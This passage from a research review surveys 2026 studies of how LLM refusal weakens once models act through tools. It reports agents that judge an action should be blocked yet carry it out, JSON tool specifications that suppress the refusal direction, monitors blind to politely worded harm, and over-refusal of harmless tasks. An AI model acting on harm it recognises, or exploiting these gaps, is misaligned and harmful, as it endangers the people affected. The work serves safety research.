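Llorente-Saguer's probe directions, derived from AdvBench and Alpaca, also generalized well. Their AUROC averaged 0.98 across 12 small models on a test that included prompts from three collections not used in training. They worked equally well after the models' refusal direction was ablated. However, two ways of reading the same layer gave directions about 73 degrees apart, and both separated harmful from harmless prompts. At least one of these directions must therefore differ greatly from any single harm axis the model may have.

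Other studies found that wording does influence refusal. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), models refused more often when a request for "a good movie" was changed to "an explicit movie", though this also changes what the user is asking for. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) concludes that models and their monitors both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. If so, both would tend to miss the same harmful requests when they are politely worded.

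### What accuracy implies about an abstract category

A probe can be perfectly accurate in a model that has no general category of harm. For example, the earlier toy model, without its refusal axis, has separate axes for weapons, fraud and stalking. A probe with a weight of 1 on every axis outputs 1 for each harmful request and 0 for each harmless one, so its AUROC is 1. But the probe combines the three signals, and the model may never do so. The judgment $J$ in Mishra and colleagues' formula has the same ambiguity. They define it as a sum over many features of the request, and a good probe could compute that sum even if the model doesn't.

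Poor accuracy is ambiguous too, because a probe can misclassify cleaned prompts even in a model with a perfect harm axis.

Leaving a whole kind of harm out of the training data, as in prediction (d), is more informative. If the probe in the three-axis model is trained without stalking requests, it puts no weight on the stalking axis and gives a stalking request a score of 0. In a model with one shared harm axis, the same request would score 1. The new kind of harm must not share vocabulary or phrasing with the old ones, because otherwise even a probe on an untrained network might pass the test. Training a text-only classifier on the same examples is a way to check for this overlap. If the classifier also recognizes the new harm, the probe's success doesn't require an abstract category. None of these studies left out a kind of harm and controlled its wording in this way.

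## Refusal when the model acts through tools

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as functions for sending email or querying a database. The prompt specifies each tool, and the model uses one by writing a structured tool call, which other software carries out. Developers train refusal mostly on conversations, so tool use tests whether a representation learned in conversation also applies in a new setting. Prediction (b) of the compression claim implies that it should, because the danger is the same whether a model describes an action or performs it.

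Refusal can fail to extend to tool use in three ways. The model may not represent the harm, it may represent the harm without this affecting its decision to refuse, or its refusals may depend on a different direction when it has tools. In principle, two measurements can distinguish these failures.

| Failure | Harm signal when the model has tools | Refusal direction computed with tools |
|---|---|---|
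| Harm not registered | Weak | Similar to the one from conversation |
| Harm registered but not passed on | Strong | Similar to the one from conversation |
| Refusal uses a different direction | Strong | Different |

If a model's refusal direction is different when it acts through tools, a monitor built on the direction found in conversation would stop working, and training that strengthens that direction might not help. The difference doesn't in itself make the model refuse less.

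### Refusal rates once tools are present

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested eight open models in conditions that went step by step from conversation to tool use. The harmful tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each task with functions that would carry it out. In the conversation condition, the models had no tools and were asked to answer in prose. The next condition added a system prompt describing an autonomous agent. In another, the researchers also gave the models the relevant tools but still asked for prose. In the last condition, they asked the models to carry out the task with the tools. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that each model refused.

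| Model | Conversation | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools present | Tool action requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8 | 98.1 | 82.6 | 79.4 |
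| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 85.0 | 78.0 |

Refusal fell in every model, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The agent prompt alone had little consistent effect. The presence of tools accounted for 35–88% of the total fall, even though the models were asked to answer in prose. The system prompt in that condition also encouraged tool calls, which conflicted with this request. When the researchers removed the encouragement, the presence of tools still accounted for 23–62% of the fall.

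The scoring differed between conditions, which may explain part of the gap. When the model had tools, the researchers checked whether it had called a harmful function, but in conversation a judge model decided whether the reply was a refusal. Some refusals in conversation may also have been for reasons other than harm. Gemma 4 12B declined 82% of harmless tasks in conversation, mostly citing a lack of tools. For harmful tasks, no model cited a lack of tools as its only reason in more than about 5% of replies, but the Llama models usually gave no reason.

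Most models also refused requests to send someone's private information to an unauthorized recipient less often when they had tools. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99.6% of these requests in conversation and 0.4% with tools. Refusal rates fell by 8–11 percentage points in the Gemma models, and the fall in GPT-OSS-20B was not statistically significant.

Tools can weaken refusal even when the harmful output is text. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models harmful questions about images, with and without tools such as zooming and text recognition. With tools, failures to refuse rose in every model, by 5.7 points on average. The tools' output seemed to matter little, because the failure rate was almost the same when the zoom tool returned the original image. Repeating the request just before the final answer lowered the failure rate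 by 7.6%. The harm may therefore have become less prominent as the context grew, but the study measured only the models' replies, so it can't show whether the harm signal weakened or its link to refusal did.

### The harm signal and the refusal direction with tools

Rodríguez and colleagues measured activations at the template token. They computed a harm direction from conversations and used it to separate harmful from harmless tasks in the tool setting, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91. The AUROC was 0.81 in Llama 3.1 8B, which refused fewer than one in ten harmful tasks when asked to act. A complete failure to represent harm is therefore unlikely.

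The harm signal does differ between the two settings. Harm directions from the two settings had cosine similarities of only 0.22–0.71, compared with at least 0.94 for two estimates from the same setting. The neurons behind the signal differed too. In the seven models other than GPT-OSS-20B, disabling the neurons most associated with harm in one setting weakened that setting's harm signal more than disabling the neurons most associated with harm in the other setting.

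Rodríguez and colleagues then compared tasks with equally strong harm signals. In conversation, the models refused at nearly every signal level, but with tools they refused only at much higher levels. Among the third of tasks with the weakest signals, refusal rates in the two settings differed by 43–98 percentage points. The researchers conclude that tools change how the harm signal affects refusal rather than how strong the signal is.

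This is consistent with the model representing harm but not using that representation to refuse. That interpretation assumes that the harm direction measures harm, which Zhao and colleagues' results make doubtful at the template token. In this study too, the harm and refusal directions were nearly as similar as estimation noise allowed. Part of the "harm signal" could therefore be a refusal signal too weak to make the model refuse.

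Evidence that the refusal direction differs between conversation and tool use comes from only two models, Ministral 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. Most of the models refused almost everything in conversation, so only these two had enough answered requests to compute a refusal direction there. In both, the two directions became less similar in deeper layers. Their similarity, as a share of the maximum that noise allowed, fell from 0.66 to 0.40 in Ministral and from 0.54 to 0.25 in Llama.

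Most of the shift in activations from conversation to action occurred once tools were available, before the researchers asked a model to act. They measured this shift along the average of two refusal directions, one computed when tools were only available and the other when the model was asked to act. Each direction also predicted which tasks the model would refuse in the other setting, with an AUROC of at least 0.78.

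### The format of tool specifications

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, looked for the part of an agent's prompt that weakens refusal. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests in conversation and 3% of the same requests as an agent. The researchers took 400 harmful requests and had another model make each one harmless with as few changes as possible. They computed a refusal direction from 280 of these pairs in conversation, then measured how well it separated harmful from harmless requests in the other 120 pairs as they added each part of the agent's prompt. The table gives the AUROC.

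| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Agent's role added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Instructions for using tools also added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool specifications also added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same specifications, in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Same format, with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |
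| Conversation as long as the full agent prompt | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

Tool specifications had the largest effect, lowering the AUROC by an average of 0.10 beyond the other parts of the prompt. The paper's figure of 0.136 includes the effect of those other parts. Specifications are usually written as structured data, with nested fields for a tool's name and inputs. Rewriting them in plain text restored most of the separation, while replacing their words with nonsense hardly helped, so the format seems to matter more than the content. Pan and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate this format with taking action when they are trained to use tools.

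A lower AUROC could mean that the model represents harm less strongly or that it represents harm along a different direction, because the researchers computed the original direction by comparing harmful with harmless requests. When they recomputed the direction from agent prompts in Llama, the AUROC rose from 0.740 to 0.834. This recovered half of the loss, which suggests that both explanations apply.

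They also computed the average change in activations that the structured format caused. For harmful requests, this change pointed away from the refusal direction at every layer in Llama. Subtracting it at moderate strength raised refusals from 5% to 47.5%, with 7.5% of outputs unusable. At twice that strength, 77.5% of outputs were unusable. The format's effect on activations therefore contributes to the loss of refusal. But subtracting a vector that points away from refusal adds to the refusal signal, so it might also make the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers ran this test only on harmful ones.

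Before the model acts, the proposed remedy, SafeKeep, gives it the request and the tool specifications in plain text and asks whether carrying out the request would be unsafe. If the model answers yes, the software blocks the tools and starts the reply with a refusal. Otherwise the agent proceeds with its usual tool specifications. On AgentHarm, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests across four models from 23.8% to 70.6%. It also reduced the success rate of prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in text that a tool returns) from 25.6% to 2.5%.

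With the usual format in the judging step, refusal of harmful requests averaged only 45.0%, so both the plain text and the extra step matter. GPT-5.4 mini was an exception: it refused more harmful requests with the usual format (66.4%) than with plain text (57.4%), but it also blocked many more harmless ones. Based on its accuracy figures, SafeKeep also reduced correct handling of harmless requests from about 98% to 89%.

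### Restoring the signal and testing the judgment

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools only weaken the refusal signal from conversation, in which case restoring the signal should bring refusal back. The study used five models and tasks from finance, healthcare, education and law. Of the harmful requests that the models refused in conversation, 10–52% led to an unsafe call when tools were available. Activity along the refusal direction from conversation fell in four of the five models, and low activity predicted unsafe calls with an AUROC of 0.76–0.86.

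Resetting this activity to its level in conversation prevented 13–34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma 3 27B. In most of these cases, the model made no call at all rather than a safer one. Of the calls the models still made, 80–96% were unsafe. The direction seems to affect whether a model makes a call more than whether the call is safe.

The directions from conversation and tool use were similar in Qwen3, Mistral and Gemma, with cosine similarities of 0.74–0.80, but not in Command R (0.39) or Llama 3.1 70B (0.21). This would suggest a weaker signal in the first three models and a different direction in the other two. The evidence for a different direction is more reliable, because Command R and Llama were the only models in which the direction passed both the ablation and addition tests, even roughly. Ablating it *raised* refusal in Qwen3 and Gemma, and adding it at its natural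 strength had no effect in Mistral.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, tested more directly whether a model's judgment of an action affects its choice to take it. They gave three models scenarios in which an action was possible but broke a stated policy, and asked them either to judge the action, with "allow" or "block", or to choose what to do next. Models sometimes judged that an action should be blocked and still preferred it. Probes trained on activations from the judging task also worked when models chose an action, with a best AUROC of 0.76–0.88 depending on the model. They worked on kinds of policy absent from their training data, so information about whether to block the action was available when the models chose.

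The model's internal judgment had little influence on its choice of action. Directions that pushed the judgment towards "block" had less than 11% of the effect on action of directions derived from the action task. Part of this gap arises because the researchers chose the action directions for their effect on the action score. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, they placed the written judgment "BLOCK" before the action and changed the activations behind that word without changing the word itself. The model's later preference between actions moved no more than it did after a random change of the same size. Supplying "BLOCK" as text in the prompt, by contrast, had a strong effect.

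Chen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of a signal that a model represents internally but doesn't pass on. However, they studied compliance with workplace policies, and they scored the models' preferences between actions instead of letting the models act.

### Recognizing harm across several screens

Computer-use agents read screenshots and operate software by clicking and typing. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave these agents tasks in which no request or page was harmful by itself. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. The water is 40 °C according to one page, and according to another the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The agent has to combine these two facts to recognize the danger, and can't rely on alarming words.

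General-purpose models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot completed the harmful action in 71–92% of runs when they did not write out their reasoning before each step, and in 18–52% when they did. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, they completed it in 1–22% of runs. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol completed the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, but they failed to complete 16–76% of the harmless versions, depending on the model and its settings.

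The researchers also showed DeepSeek models all the relevant pages at once and asked whether to proceed. With thinking, the models answered "stop" for 90–97% of harmful tasks and 9–15% of harmless ones. When acting, they still carried out 18–51% of the harmful tasks, and they had answered "stop" for 81–89% of those they carried out. Without thinking, they judged the tasks poorly, answering "stop" for 62–73% of harmful tasks and 38–44% of harmless ones.

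The models often failed to detect the harm when run without thinking, whereas with thinking they often detected it and proceeded anyway. In 81–87% of one DeepSeek model's harmful runs, the conflict appeared in the reasoning before the agent confirmed the booking.

An agent that correctly judges a task when shown all the pages together may not have made the same judgment when it acted. Zhou and colleagues paused a DeepSeek model's runs just before the final click and asked it whether to continue. The model answered "stop" in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the fact about the person was on the booking site, but in only 2–14% when the fact had appeared in an earlier email. Some failures with thinking may therefore also be failures to recognize harm at the time of the action.

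These agents seem to make poor use of on-screen facts in general, not only facts about safety. When Zhou and colleagues replaced some of the dangers with budget limits that appeared only on screen, the DeepSeek model broke these limits in 100% of runs without thinking and 92.6% with thinking, compared with 82.3% and 52.6% for the matching safety limits. The researchers didn't measure activations, so we can't tell from their data whether the agents used a different refusal direction.

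*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) found a similar gap between judgment and action in agents that operate phones. Neurons associated with safety were much less active when a model had to carry out a harmful task than when it had to judge one. This suggests that the harm signal itself can be weaker during action, although some of those neurons might be involved in producing the judgment rather than in representing harm.

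### How far training and probes carry over

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested whether refusal learned in conversation extends to tool calls. They fine-tuned seven models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, none of which involved tools. They then gave the models 296 other harmful requests and measured how often each called a tool for reading a web page. In Mistral Nemo the rate fell by 61.5 percentage points, in Hermes 3 by 54.8 and in Llama 3.1 8B by 19.6. These three models still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests, so refusal can extend to tool calls without any training on them. The other four models lost some or all of their ability to use tools normally, so their results provide little evidence on this question.

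The researchers also steered the original models with a refusal direction computed from conversations without tools. Compared with random steering, this reduced harmful tool calls by 5.8 points in Llama, 33.3 in Hermes and 71.4 in Mistral Nemo. The three models ranked in the same order in the training experiment. Training in conversation may transfer best where the refusal direction from conversation already controls tool calls, though three models with one training run each are too few to establish this. In Qwen2.5 7B, the same kind of steering increased harmful calls by 11.9 points.

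A model can also refuse in writing and still make a harmful tool call in the same reply. Before fine-tuning, 33.6% of harmful calls came with a written refusal. The calls did no damage themselves because the tool only fetched a page, but Nawal and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the models' responses after harmful calls were harmful.

It is less certain that these representations cover dangers that arise only from how an agent uses a tool. Jiao and Anderson found no shared direction for harmful content and unsafe tool use. They also tested guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe for other systems. On matched pairs of safe and unsafe tool use, the guards' verdicts were no better than chance, but directions in their activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly.

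Jiao and Anderson then trained a probe on six collections of agent records. Its average macro-F1, a score that weights the safe and unsafe classes equally, was 80.7 on new records from the same collections. When they trained on five collections and tested on the sixth, rotating through all six, the average fell to 62.6. The collections differ in format as well as in the dangers they contain, so not all of this drop comes from unfamiliar kinds of harm.
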